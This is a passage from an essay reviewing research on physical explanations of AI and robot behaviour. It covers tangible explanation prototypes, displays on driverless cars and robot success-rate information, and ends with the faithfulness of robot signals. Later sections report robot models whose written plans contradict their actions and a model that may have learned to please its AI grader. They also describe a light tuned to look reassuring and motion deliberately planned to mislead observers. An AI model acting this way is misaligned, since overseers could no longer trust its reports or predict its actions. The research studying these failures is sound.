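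BMI adds 10 points to the predicted risk if it comes first and 25 if it comes after age, so its Shapley value is 17.5. Age adds 5 or 20, which gives 12.5. The BMI slider would be stiffer, which would correctly indicate that BMI matters more. But if this person brought her BMI down to normal, her predicted risk would fall by 25 points, from 40% to 15%. Much of BMI's effect depends on her age, and two separate stiffnesses cannot show that. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that relevance scores can miss such interactions. The table with movable objects would do better here, because she could lower the BMI and see the full drop in the prediction.

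Väänänen, Colley and Häkkilä (2024) summarise a test in which ten people, working in pairs, tried two mock-ups while a researcher played the AI. One used Lego blocks to show the two factors, such as cost and preparation time, that had most influenced a recipe recommendation. The other had a puck that people moved to see how two factors affected a recommended jogging route. Participants liked the Lego blocks, but some thought they were a tool for filtering recipes. The researchers added a picture of Amazon's Alexa to make clear that the recommendation did not come from the blocks. With a robot, the same confusion could lead an owner to believe she had changed its behaviour when she had only explored an explanation of it.

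Designers find this work difficult too. In *Making AI Understandable by Making it Tangible*, Ghajargar and Bardzell (2022) made a set of concept cards to prompt ideas for physical AI and tried them in online sessions and interviews. Participants found the task "too abstract", although it gave them new perspectives and helped them think beyond humanlike forms.

### A pinball machine and a stuffed instrument

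Participants in a 2025 workshop worked with two sets of cards, one naming properties of language models and the other naming features of physical interaction. They also had cardboard, fabric, stone and other materials. In *Matters of Explanation* (2025), Klumbytė and Draude describe how their group of five used the cards to build a cardboard pinball machine that explains temperature.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random a language model's choice of words is. The model gives each possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

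probability of a word = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all possible words

T is the temperature. If there were only three possible words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be as follows.

| Temperature | Word scoring 2 | Word scoring 1 | Word scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

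The start of a line from a computer-generated poem of 1967, such as "a house of", is written on the machine. Each of three felt balls stands for a word that could complete the line. The player sets the balls against a gate, sticks wooden pins into the board and lifts the gate. The first ball to reach the middle of a sponge funnel supplies the word. With few pins, the middle ball will probably get there first, and adding pins makes the result more random.

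A player can see from this that the model chooses words partly by chance, and that temperature changes the odds. The middle ball is most likely only because of its position, whereas a real model calculates its scores from the preceding text, so the player doesn't learn where the odds come from. The two outer balls should also have roughly equal chances, but the formula always gives the second-best word a higher chance than the third.

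Klumbytė and Draude's other example is an instrument that the artist Mika Satomi made by joining used stuffed animals together and filling them with conductive wool. Sensors detect where someone touches the instrument and how hard. Machine learning software links certain touches to settings on a voice synthesiser and predicts settings for touches it was not trained on. Squeezing and stroking the animals produces eerie vowel sounds that blend into one another.

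While playing the instrument, Klumbytė began to notice patterns and could vary the strength and type of sound. Some patterns were hard to repeat because nothing marked the sensors or the touches that the software had learned. The instrument gives its player a feel for how a model extends its training to new cases, but it doesn't show which responses come directly from the training and which the model extrapolates. The owner of a household robot would particularly want to know that.

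### Understanding that develops in use

According to Klumbytė and Draude, most work on explanation treats it as communication. On this view, a good explanation conveys the system's internal logic and leaves the person with a measurable amount of understanding. They accept that this view is useful, but argue that understanding is a process that develops as people deal with a system, its materials and one another. They draw on cognitive science research that treats thinking as something people do with their bodies and surroundings as well as their brains.

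Klumbytė and Draude's main evidence comes from building the pinball machine. The group kept discussing whether the machine represented temperature accurately, and whether it had to. While building it, Klumbytė and Draude came to see a language model as a machine for generating probable words, not the search engine or source of truth it is popularly pictured as. *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency* (2026) describes artists working in a similar way. Dancers, for example, have explored a model's settings by moving and relating its output to their movements.

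Engineers who aim to send a correct message have the advantage of being able to define failure. If a robot is unsure where a chair leg goes and its teacher believes the robot is sure, the signal has failed. Someone who treats understanding as a process has no single message to check. But people often need practice before they can read a signal, so a short test of whether a message got through may miss what they would learn in a month.

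Practice can also leave people with the wrong idea. Users of the randomly changing toolbar thought it was trying to help them, and people who taught a decision tree on twelve maps hardly got better at teaching it. Klumbytė and Draude, who call their examples vignettes, learned about temperature by designing and building the machine. Someone who only plays with the finished version may learn much less. Whatever process designers prefer, they still have to ask people to predict what the system will do next.

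*Grasping AI* (Murray-Rust, Lupetti and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to teaching designers. It describes nine short exercises, intended to create "experiences rather than explanations", that were added to a 20-week design course at Delft University of Technology for 100 students in 28 teams. Exercises that used metaphors or had students act out an interaction made questions about training, consent and autonomy more concrete. The evidence consists of written reactions from each team and interviews with seven coaches and 12 students who chose to take part. It shows that the exercises helped designers reflect on AI, but not whether they helped designers predict it.

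### A lever that follows the model's predictions

An electronic instrument called EMPI offers a better test, because its makers tested it with the physical part switched on and off. *Understanding Musical Predictions With an Embodied Interface for Musical Machine Learning* (Martin, Glette and colleagues, 2020) describes the instrument as a small box with a speaker and two levers. The player moves one lever to change the pitch of a sound. When she stops for three seconds, a neural network continues playing, and a motor moves the other lever to match, until she starts again.

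The network takes in the lever's latest position and the time since its previous movement. It then gives probabilities for the next position and when the lever will reach it, as a weighted mixture of five bell-shaped distributions:

p(next position, time until then) = w₁N₁ + w₂N₂ + w₃N₃ + w₄N₄ + w₅N₅

Each N is one distribution, and the weights w add up to 1. The software picks a distribution at random according to the weights, draws a movement from it, and feeds that movement back into the network to get the next one. Suppose the network gives a weight of 0.6 to a movement near the bottom of the range and 0.4 to one near the top. The lever goes to one or the other, and the player sees that movement but not the alternative or the model's confidence.

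The researchers trained one version of the network on 65 minutes of human improvisation, a second on regular wave patterns and a third on random noise. Twelve performers each improvised twice with every version, for up to five minutes each time. The motorised lever moved in one session and stayed still in the other, but the performers could hear the network's playing both times.

Nobody told the performers about the three versions during the session, but in general they could tell the versions apart. Several noticed that the noise version didn't respond to their playing. This supports Klumbytė and Draude's claim that people can learn about a model by using it. But the moving lever didn't significantly change answers to any of eight survey questions, including whether performers understood the network's responses. Six people preferred the lever moving, three preferred it still and three had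 no preference. One performer compared the moving lever to eye contact between musicians, while another closed their eyes when it was on.

Martin and colleagues think the lever may have affected how long people played, but their text and chart caption contradict each other on whether playing times varied more with or without it. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The sound also gave performers much the same information as the lever, so physical movement might help more with a silent system.

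None of these projects compared an object with a screen that gave the same explanation. The closest comparison is the study of inflatable pouches on robot arms, which shortened lessons but did not help people find the missing part of a task significantly more accurately than a screen did. Research on ordinary data offers some support for physical objects. In *Comparing Understanding and Memorization in Physicalization and VR Visualization*, Ren and Hornecker (2021) compared a physical model of a data set with a virtual-reality version and concluded that virtual reality significantly hindered people's work with the data. They attributed this partly to the technical set-up, so the result may reflect the drawbacks of headsets as much as the merits of objects. A data set also doesn't change while people study it, unlike a robot's policy.

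### How much of a model an object can show

A physical object may only have to show the part of a model that matters to its user. This view draws on Colley and colleagues' call for "usable explanation", which they judge by a person's whole experience of using the system. It offers a reply to the objection that no object can represent a network with millions of parameters. Even EMPI's tiny network has about 13,600 parameters, by a count based on its layer sizes, and its lever shows one position at a time.

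*Workshop on Tangible xAI*, by Angelini, Couture and colleagues, describes a 2022 event where participants sketched designs of both kinds for networks that analyse images. One group represented each layer as a transparent box with a filter over the picture, so stacking more boxes would add more layers. This could help a student learn how such networks are built, but it wouldn't help a doctor understand why a network had flagged a particular X-ray.

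Another group proposed that a doctor looking for breast cancer could cover part of an X-ray with playdough and see at once how the prediction changed. If it changed a lot when she covered one shadow, the network had probably relied on that shadow. The real network still does the calculation, so the playdough doesn't have to represent it. This is the most convincing design in the field, though the group only made a prototype. But if the doctor divided the image into 100 squares, she would need 100 steps to test each square and 4,950 to test every pair. The network might also react to the playdough itself if its training data included no covered X-rays.

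People can physically handle every part of a calculation if it is small enough. *Briteller* (2025) uses light and colour filters to teach children how a recommendation system matches a person with an item. The system multiplies the person's interest in each feature by how much of that feature the item has, then adds the results. If a child's interest is 0.9 for animals and 0.2 for sport, a video that scores 1 for animals and 0.5 for sport gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Light suits this calculation because a filter that lets half the light through multiplies its brightness by 0.5.

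An object can also seem to give people more control over a model than they have. In *Diffusion TV*, Park (2026) converted a 1987 television so that turning its antenna changes a screen of noise into a clear picture of an animal. The pictures are real intermediate stages from an image generator, but the software made them in advance, so viewers can use the antenna to see how an image takes shape but not to influence it. Older visitors used the set easily, while some younger ones struggled, so an object that is obvious to one person may puzzle another. Park relied on informal observation and does not claim that the work gives people a precise understanding of the model.

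Connecting the object to a working model also matters when the model learns. The cardboard pinball machine would stay the same after any update, whereas the playdough would immediately show how the new network responded. EMPI's lever looked the same whichever network moved it, but performers still noticed the difference. A reasonable answer to Ghajargar and colleagues' question is therefore to keep the object's shape and controls fixed, connect it to the current model and let only its responses change. Väänänen and colleagues suggest a physical bar that becomes harder to push as a factor becomes more important. An owner could notice an update this way if she remembered how stiff the bar was before the update.

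## Whether physical signals help people predict the robot

A bar that stiffens after an update is useful only if it helps the robot's owner predict the robot better. Supporters of added signals expect it to, because a signal can correct her mental model before the robot surprises her. Sceptics reply that people already read a machine's motion, and that lights and displays mostly make them comfortable or too trusting. Both sides can cite experiments, partly because researchers have measured different things.

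### Four measures that studies often mix

| Measure | What researchers record | Example at a road crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | Whether a person's forecast matches what the machine then does | She expects the car to stop, and it does |
| Task performance | Speed, errors or safety in the task itself | She crosses sooner |
| Felt understanding | Her own rating of how well she understood | She agrees that the car's behaviour made sense |
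| Trust | Her rating of the machine, or how far she relies on it | She steps out without checking the car's speed |

A signal can improve one of these and leave another unchanged or worse. In the chair-building study, for example, displays led to better lessons, but nobody tested the teachers' predictions. The legibility experiments are stronger evidence on prediction, because many of them asked people to name the robot's goal before the robot reached it.

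More trust isn't always better. If a machine works 70% of the time but its user relies on it as if it worked 95% of the time, she over-trusts it, and a signal that raises her trust further does harm. A questionnaire that treats high trust as a good result cannot detect over-trust.

### The dispute over displays on driverless cars

External displays on automated vehicles are the best test of the dispute, because researchers have run many controlled experiments on them. A pedestrian only has to predict whether the car will stop, and researchers can infer her prediction from whether she crosses or waits.

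These displays include strips of light, words, symbols, images projected onto the road, and eyes or a smile on the front of the car. Some give an instruction, such as "Walk", and others report what the car is doing, such as "Braking". Interest in them began with carmakers' concept cars around 2015 and 2016, according to *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022). By mid-2019 there were 70 designs.

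The usual argument for displays is that drivers and pedestrians negotiate through eye contact and gestures, which disappear when nobody is driving. De Winter and Dodou also argue that an automated car has a definite plan and could show it before acting on it, which seems to me a better reason. A human driver can signal a turn but has no good way to signal that she is about to slow down. They add that unclear movement contributes to a large share of today's accidents between vehicles and pedestrians, so some people evidently can't tell what a vehicle will do from its motion alone.

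Sceptics doubt that pedestrians and drivers make much eye contact for physical signals to replace. At night or when the windscreen reflects light, pedestrians often cannot see the driver, and they cross by judging the car's speed and distance. In a 2019 field study, *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers took a car that appeared driverless and had no display through everyday traffic. Some pedestrians were surprised and others noticed nothing unusual, but all crossed in front of it.

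This shows that people can manage routine encounters without a display, but not whether a display would have helped them predict the car, since a pedestrian who waits until the car has almost stopped hardly needs to predict anything. De Winter and Dodou also cite tests in real traffic in which pedestrians often failed to notice the display, or looked at the car no more often when it had one.

*Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites research in which displays shortened crossings by about one second, and notes that this may not justify their cost. The disagreement was unresolved when Eisele completed the dissertation *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* in 2025.

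### What a correct display adds

A correct display usually helps people predict what a car will do when only one car is approaching. In *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles* (2019), people in a virtual street held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The displays tested included a front brake light, a smile, the word "Walk" and a moving strip of light. With each display, people's feeling of safety matched the car's behaviour better than with no display. This comes close to measuring correct prediction, because the researchers could compare each button press with what the car did next.

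The benefit of a display probably depends on how clearly the car's motion already shows what it will do. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) cites evidence that displays are particularly helpful when a car is moving slowly or its intention is hard to see. A car moving slowly towards a crossing could be about to stop or pull away, and its speed does little to show which.

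Experiments can also make a signal look clearer than it would be on the street, because researchers often explain it first. For example, participants in *eHMI for All* (2026) read that a light strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. Most pedestrians will get no such explanation. According to de Winter and Dodou, they get used to new displays after a few encounters, though it is less certain that they would remember the meaning under stress.

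### A display that is wrong

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when a display that people have learned to rely on fails. Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a room-sized simulator where they could walk freely. A car came round a corner at 48 kilometres an hour and either stopped for them or drove on. Usually when it stopped, a white band of light around the car pulsed. The researchers had made the band brighter after some people overlooked it in pilot tests.

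The light came on one second before the car began to slow for half the participants, and one second after for the other half. Both groups stepped out earlier when the light was on than when the car stopped without it, and the early light led to earlier crossings than the late one. With the light, participants also felt less at risk, reported understanding the car better and trusted it more.

In the first 36 crossings, the light came on 18 times, and the car stopped every time. On the 37th, the light came on but the car kept going. The car was 38 metres away when the light appeared, so it reached the crossing in less than three seconds. Thirty-five percent of participants walked onto the road, and some were far enough out for the virtual car to hit them. When a car drove on without showing the light, people almost never stepped out.

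Recklessness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had already excluded seven people who repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't stopping. The instructions had told everyone to decide according to whether the car was giving way, but about a third of them apparently watched the light instead.

Trust fell to around 2 out of 10 right after the failure, then recovered quickly. When the light failed again 13 crossings later, nobody in the early-light group was on the road as the car passed, but some people in the late-light group were. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people who got the early light had time to learn to wait and check that the car was slowing.

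An early signal is valuable because it comes before the car slows down, but that also means nobody can check it yet against the car's motion. At this speed the car travels about 13 metres in the second before it brakes, and during that second a correct light looks the same as a faulty one. A light that comes on after braking has begun is safer to rely on, but it adds less to what people can already see from the car's motion.

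A rough calculation shows how reliable a display would have to be. Suppose a city has a million such crossings a day, and the display saves one second on each but is wrong once in every 100,000. Pedestrians would save about 278 hours a day in total, but ten would see a wrong signal, and at the rate in this experiment three or four of those would step out. Emergency braking would prevent some of the collisions. The number who step out could also be much lower, because people may be more careful with a real car than with a virtual one.

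This can happen even when a display works properly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might correctly signal that it is stopping for someone further down the road. A pedestrian it hasn't detected could think the message is meant for her.

### Several displays at once

Most early experiments involved one pedestrian and one car. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) put 45 people on a virtual street with a stream of automated cars in each of two lanes. In every trial, the cars in one lane gave way and those in the other did not. The cars in each lane had no display, a display reporting the car's state ("Braking" or "Driving"), or a display giving an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop").

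The researchers recorded how long people waited before crossing. They also measured a safety margin, the time between a person leaving the path of the cars in the near lane and the next car arriving there. They counted a margin below 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

| Display in the near lane | Display in the far lane | Average wait (seconds) | Average margin in the near lane (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
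| None | None | 11.7 | 2.6 |
| State | None | 8.9 | 1.7 |
| Instruction | None | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| None | State | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| None | Instruction | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| State | State | 15.0 | 1.6 |
| Instruction | Instruction | 13.6 | 1.9 |
| State | Instruction | 14.2 | 1.2 |
| Instruction | State | 13.4 | 1.4 |

The safety margin was smaller with every arrangement of displays than with none, and it was smallest when the two lanes used different kinds. People set off sooner when only one lane had displays, so the researchers could have concluded that displays help if they had measured only waiting time. When both lanes had displays, people waited longer than with none, presumably because they had more to read and reconcile.

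Instructions were riskier than reports when only the far lane had displays and its cars were giving way. The researchers judged that "Walk" misled 53% of people about the near lane, where the cars were not stopping, compared with 11% for "Braking". People counted as misled if they looked at the near cars and waited for less time than people normally did, so being misled did not always mean walking in front of a car. The difference makes sense because "Walk" sounds like advice about the whole road, while "Braking" is clearly about one car.

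Participants nevertheless rated the instructions as more useful and more satisfying than the reports, so a designer who chose between the two displays by asking people which they liked would probably have picked the more dangerous one. Participants who said they trusted the displays more also had more serious conflicts in the near lane, while those who said they knew more about the displays had fewer. These are correlations from questionnaires completed after the crossings, so they don't show that trust caused the conflicts.

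One possible remedy is to link the cars so that their displays all give the same message. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested this idea in virtual reality with 32 people. Linking could remove contradictions between the connected cars, but it would not include ordinary cars with human drivers.

### The 2025 ISO guidance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles — Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* (ISO/PAS 23735) in 2025 to prepare for later standards. The guidance covers vehicles that drive themselves without a human ready to take over. ISO accepts that displays will help other road users in certain circumstances, but treats new communication channels as optional.

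For carmakers that do fit displays, the guidance covers how to coordinate the signal with the car's motion, make it easy to learn and make clear whom it addresses, as well as its position, viewing angle, colour and brightness. The guidance also treats motion itself as a signal. ISO defines a "kinematic gesture" as a characteristic way of changing speed that lets others understand what a vehicle is going to do, and warns that a standard braking style might work well in one region and confuse people in another. Toyota's Collaborative Safety Research Center, which contributed research to the document, emphasises that communicating through movement could reduce unnecessary hardware.

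The history of turn signals in the guidance is somewhat encouraging for supporters of displays. An inventor filed a patent in 1909 for hand-shaped lights to show a car's intended movements, but flashing indicators didn't become almost universal on new cars until around 1965. Drivers now read them without thinking because every car uses them in the same way. Household robots have no shared convention, so a blue light on one maker's arm could mean something different on another's.

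### Success rates and failure descriptions

A pedestrian has to make one yes-or-no prediction about a familiar kind of machine, while the owner of a household robot has to predict whether it will manage a task she has never seen it try. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang et al., 2026) examines which information helps people make the owner's kind of prediction. The study presented this information as text, but with a real robot, a screen or headset could show it.

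The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who didn't finish or repeatedly failed attention checks. The remaining 101 judged 16 tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door or putting an eggplant in a pot. The tasks and videos came from published evaluations of three robot models. On average, the robots succeeded about 66% of the time.

Before each task, a participant saw none or some combination of four pieces of information: the robot's estimate of how often it would succeed, its estimate of how it was most likely to fail, its actual success rate on a similar task, and a typical failure on that similar task. For the bottle of tea, the robot might estimate a 20% chance of success and warn that it could pick up the wrong object, although it had succeeded in 80% of attempts at a similar task.

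Participants then rated how confident they were that the robot would succeed, whether they had enough information, and how comfortable they would be with the robot doing the task at home. Finally, they watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The software selected the video at random according to the robot's real success rate, so a robot that worked 80% of the time had an 80% chance of being shown succeeding.

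| Information | People felt better informed | People predicted better | Rated it useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's estimated success rate | Yes | Yes | 79% |
| Robot's estimated failure | Yes | No significant effect | 63% |
| Actual success rate on a similar task | Yes | No significant effect | 84% |
| Actual failure on a similar task | Yes | No significant effect | 71% |

Every kind of information made people feel better informed, but only one made their predictions more accurate. The success rate on a similar task, the kind that most people called useful, did not improve accuracy. People evidently cannot tell very well which information improves their predictions.

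Even when people were given the robot's estimated success rate, their predictions were right only 61.9% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right about 66% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers inferred yes-or-no predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. Still, the result is weak given that the information was unusually good. The "estimates" were measured success rates presented as the robot's own, and a real robot's estimates for a new task would often be worse.

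Failure descriptions can help people prepare for a robot's mistakes even if they don't help people predict whether it will make them. Sheidlower and colleagues give the example of a robot putting a vase on a shelf. An owner who knows the robot might drop the vase can stand ready to catch it. A test that measures only how well people predict success or failure misses this benefit. Failure descriptions did not make people more comfortable with the robot, but that may be the right reaction to learning how it can fail.

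Higher success rates made people more comfortable with the robot and more willing to have it do the task at home. People may also have trusted the robot too much, since its estimated success rate averaged only about 76% on the tasks where they were most confident. That rate is too low to justify so much confidence, particularly when the robot is carrying something breakable.

People used the information in different ways. Thirty-one said they preferred real results, and 30 preferred the robot's estimates. One participant distrusted any estimate below 70%, and 19 said that a result from another task was useful only if the task was similar enough. Some wanted to know how fast or strong the robot was, how it learned from mistakes and how serious a failure might be.

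The researchers also set up a robot arm in a university lobby, where 14 people watched it repeatedly try to put soup cans on a shelf. This part of the study did not test people's predictions. The arm ran a diffusion policy trained for this one task, not a foundation model. It usually succeeded but sometimes missed a can, dropped one or pushed one into the shelf. Most people again rated all four kinds of information as useful, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Seeing the arm in person seems to have made the risks more concrete. One participant worried about a can cracking a tile floor, and another wanted to know whether a failure might hurt someone.

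### An experiment that would settle the dispute

None of these experiments tested how signals affect people when the machine changes. The simulated car followed the same rules throughout, apart from two planned failures, and Sheidlower and colleagues used prerecorded videos. The sessions were also short, at about an hour for the crossings and 34 minutes for the online tasks. Kaleefathullah and colleagues call for research on how trust develops over the long term, and Sheidlower and colleagues say it is still unclear how well people's expectations match a robot's performance as they gain experience with it.

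A better experiment would let people live or work with a robot long enough to form habits, then update the robot. Participants would predict its behaviour in the same situations before and after the update, and only half of them would get the signal. The situations should include some where the update changed the robot's behaviour and some where it didn't, because the signal's effect may not show in a total score. Suppose everyone predicts 18 of 20 situations correctly before the update, and the update changes the robot's behaviour in ten of the 20. The results afterwards might look like this, with numbers invented for illustration.

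| Signal after the update | Unchanged situations predicted correctly | Changed situations predicted correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| A light showing that an update took place | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| A display of which tasks changed | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 16 of 20 |

The total was the same with the light as with no signal, but the light made people doubt things they were right about. Only the display improved their mental model of the robot.

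Participants should also give each prediction as a probability, which would separate good judgement from mere confidence. Researchers can score it with

score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a lower score is better. For a robot that succeeds 66% of the time, a person who always says 66% scores 0.22 on average. One who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who always says 90% scores 0.28. By this measure, an over-confident owner does worse than one who admits she has no idea.

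To test the sceptics' view fairly, a further group should have a robot that moves legibly but has no added signal. Researchers should also make the signal wrong a few times when it is harmless, to see whether people still check the robot's motion. They should test people's predictions again several weeks later, since those without a signal may catch up by watching the robot. If they catch up within a day, the signal helps little in a kitchen, though a day of wrong predictions would matter much more around a machine that can crush a hand.

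## Whether the signals report the real decision

A signal could pass that experiment and still mislead people about why the robot acts as it does. A faithful signal reports what determines the system's behaviour. Faithfulness matters most when conditions change, because a signal that only happened to match the behaviour may then stop matching it.

Suppose a robot arm in a kitchen has a green light that is meant to show that the arm has recognised an object as fragile and will grip it gently. The light can fail to match the arm's actual decision in three ways.

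The signal may come from a different module than the action. A separate image classifier might switch on the light whenever it detects glass, while the policy independently chooses a grip from the camera images. The light would then come on even if the policy gripped a wine glass as it would a tin and broke it.

The signal may simplify the policy so much that it leaves out exceptions. Engineers might control the light with a short rule fitted to the arm's past behaviour, such as "gentle with anything made of glass". If the rule matches the policy in 98 of 100 test grasps and the other two are wet glasses, the light will be wrong whenever the arm handles wet glasses, as it would during washing-up.

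Or the maker may have optimised the light to look reassuring. If owners give better reviews to arms that show green more often, and the maker adjusts the light to improve reviews, the light will show green more often without any change in the grip.

Even perfect agreement between light and grip doesn't prove that the light is faithful. The policy might grip glasses gently only because its training recordings showed them on a white tablecloth. The light would then match the grip until someone changed the tablecloth.

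### Sensible plans and contrary actions

Many recent robot models write a short plan in words before they move, and a screen or speaker could relay it to the owner. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) call disagreement between a robot's reasoning and its behaviour "reasoning-action misalignment". The robot may produce a sensible plan and act against it, or act correctly for the wrong internal reasons. They treat clumsiness as a separate problem, as when a robot follows its plan to pick up a bag of crisps but crushes them.

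The paper argues that this misalignment undermines trust, complicates oversight and makes failures harder to anticipate and debug. Acting correctly for the wrong reason is probably the more troublesome case, because the owner sees a good plan followed by a good result and has no cause to look further. The paper proposes categories and a research agenda, so experiments are needed to show how often such disagreements occur.

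### How often plans and actions agree

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model that alternates between writing a plan and moving a simulated arm. On familiar tasks its plans were always right, and most failures happened because the arm's movements didn't follow the plan. In one example the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm took the cream cheese. The model produces words and movements in separate output stages, much as a separate classifier might control the kitchen arm's light.

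To fix this, they generated ten possible series of movements for each plan, simulated the results, and used the first series whose result matched the plan, according to another AI model. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% on new combinations of them. It also makes the plan more faithful, because the plan now helps decide which movements the arm makes. A real kitchen robot would need a good simulation of the kitchen to do the same.

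Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found much worse agreement between reasoning and movement in DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes new reasoning before every ten movements. In simulated tasks, 81% of its texts included an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper then moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 millimetres in the other 76.1%. Some of these last cases may be harmless, because an arm still travelling towards an object does not need to close its gripper yet. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. When the text called for letting go, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%.

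The researchers also replaced the model's reasoning before it chose its movements, and ran the same 100 trials with each version.

| Reasoning given to the model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Stated actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though an effect of about 10 percentage points could go undetected in 100 trials. Replacing the text did change the gripper command in 19% to 27% of the edited stretches of movement, but the changes were not clearly related to what the new words meant.

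Karnik and colleagues then built software that detects likely errors while the model is writing and steers it towards better words. With this help, the model was right 90.2% of the time about whether it was holding something, up from 69.3%. But its task completion rate barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%, and the gripper followed the stated intention only 14.0% of the time. An owner reading the model's text would have had a much more accurate description of the scene but still little idea what the gripper would do next.

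The same model relies more on its text in other situations. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, used ten tasks set in a single scene, so the camera image couldn't show which one the robot should do. When they swapped the object names in the instructions, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", success fell by 85.8 percentage points. They then kept the bad instruction but supplied the reasoning the model would have written for the correct one. This recovered 47.8 of the lost points, so the reasoning helped decide the action.

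When the instruction was correct and only the reasoning named the wrong objects, success fell by 20.8 points. Karnik and colleagues found no such loss, perhaps because they changed the text differently and used other tasks. A designer who finds that a model's reasoning drives its actions on one set of tasks therefore can't assume that it does so on another.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found that the decisions of a driving model that reasons first depend strongly on that reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a false version cut the model's score for navigation decisions from 72.14% to 11.84%. But when they trained models to decide first and explain afterwards, the models performed better, both at driving and at handling objects. An explanation written after a decision cannot have influenced it, so although these better-performing models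 may describe their decisions correctly, nothing in their design ensures that they will.

### One driving model, two results

Agreement can vary even within one kind of task. Karnik and colleagues describe a simulated car approaching a junction with a yellow left-turn arrow and a green light for traffic going straight. The driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, wrote that it should go because of the green light, and it went. When the researchers substituted reasoning that mentioned the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop. In 300 difficult scenes, software that corrected the reasoning as the model wrote it reduced the share of drives with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%.

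Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tested the same model by editing hazards into camera images. When they added a cyclist, the model's plan was to yield, but it steered without slowing down. Another model, trained only to predict accurate paths, generated a written instruction to slow down but then sped up.

One study distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. The researchers measured agreement with five checks on each piece of reasoning, including whether it fitted the scene and whether the car's path matched both the planned manoeuvre and the reason given for it. In about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, a model trained only on paths passed all five checks 43.4% of the time. A model also rewarded for consistency passed 61.4% of the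 time, but its paths were slightly less accurate.

That improvement is hard to interpret. The reward came from a critic trained on judgements by Google's Gemini, and Gemini also marked the final test, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that Gemini rates highly. The model recognised the hazard and responded for that reason in only five of 66 scenes with added hazards (7.6%), while the model trained only on paths did so in three. Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's reasoning could be perfectly consistent with its action even if it computed the action in another way.

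### Looking inside the model

Engineers could avoid relying on the model's words if they could find the internal activity that drives its movements and connect a light to that. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, took a step towards this. They studied a type of layer whose output is a weighted sum:

layer output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

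Each v is a list of numbers fixed by training, and each a is an activation that depends on what the robot currently sees and on its instruction. The researchers translated each v into the words it makes most likely, and grouped the v's associated with a concept such as "slow". They then held that group's activations at a set value while the robot worked.

In ten simulated tasks, forcing the "fast" group moved the robot's hand about 28% further on average than forcing the "slow" one. Another test used a physical arm, whose model was trained on 120 recordings of the arm moving a toy seal to a plate at various speeds. The instructions in those recordings never mentioned speed. Forcing "slow" gave the smallest movements in ten runs, and it worked better than adding the word to the instruction. However, the arm carried out only the unaltered model's movements, while software calculated what the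 altered versions would have done. The physical test therefore shows what speed the model chose, but not whether the arm would have reached it.

In a separate test, the arm did carry out the altered movements. Forcing "low" kept a toy penguin lower on its way to a basket, but forcing "fast" or "high" made little difference on the physical arm, possibly because the model already treated its normal movement as fast and high.

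The experiments are good evidence that such concepts can influence movement, but they do not yet provide a light that an owner could use. They tested how the robot's movement changed when a concept was forced on. A light would instead have to detect from the model's ordinary activity that the arm was about to slow down. A group of activations may also mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which an owner would want to tell apart.

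Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a given v can shift between models, between tasks and over time. An update might therefore leave the light reading a part of the network that no longer controls speed.

### Signals that mislead

A designer can also make a signal unfaithful on purpose. Dragan reversed the mathematics of legible motion so that the planner raises the probability an observer gives to the wrong goal. In the earlier example, a robot heading for goal A could first swing out on goal B's side, through (−1.5, 2). At that point the observer would give A a probability of only 0.24, compared with 0.61 halfway along the direct path.

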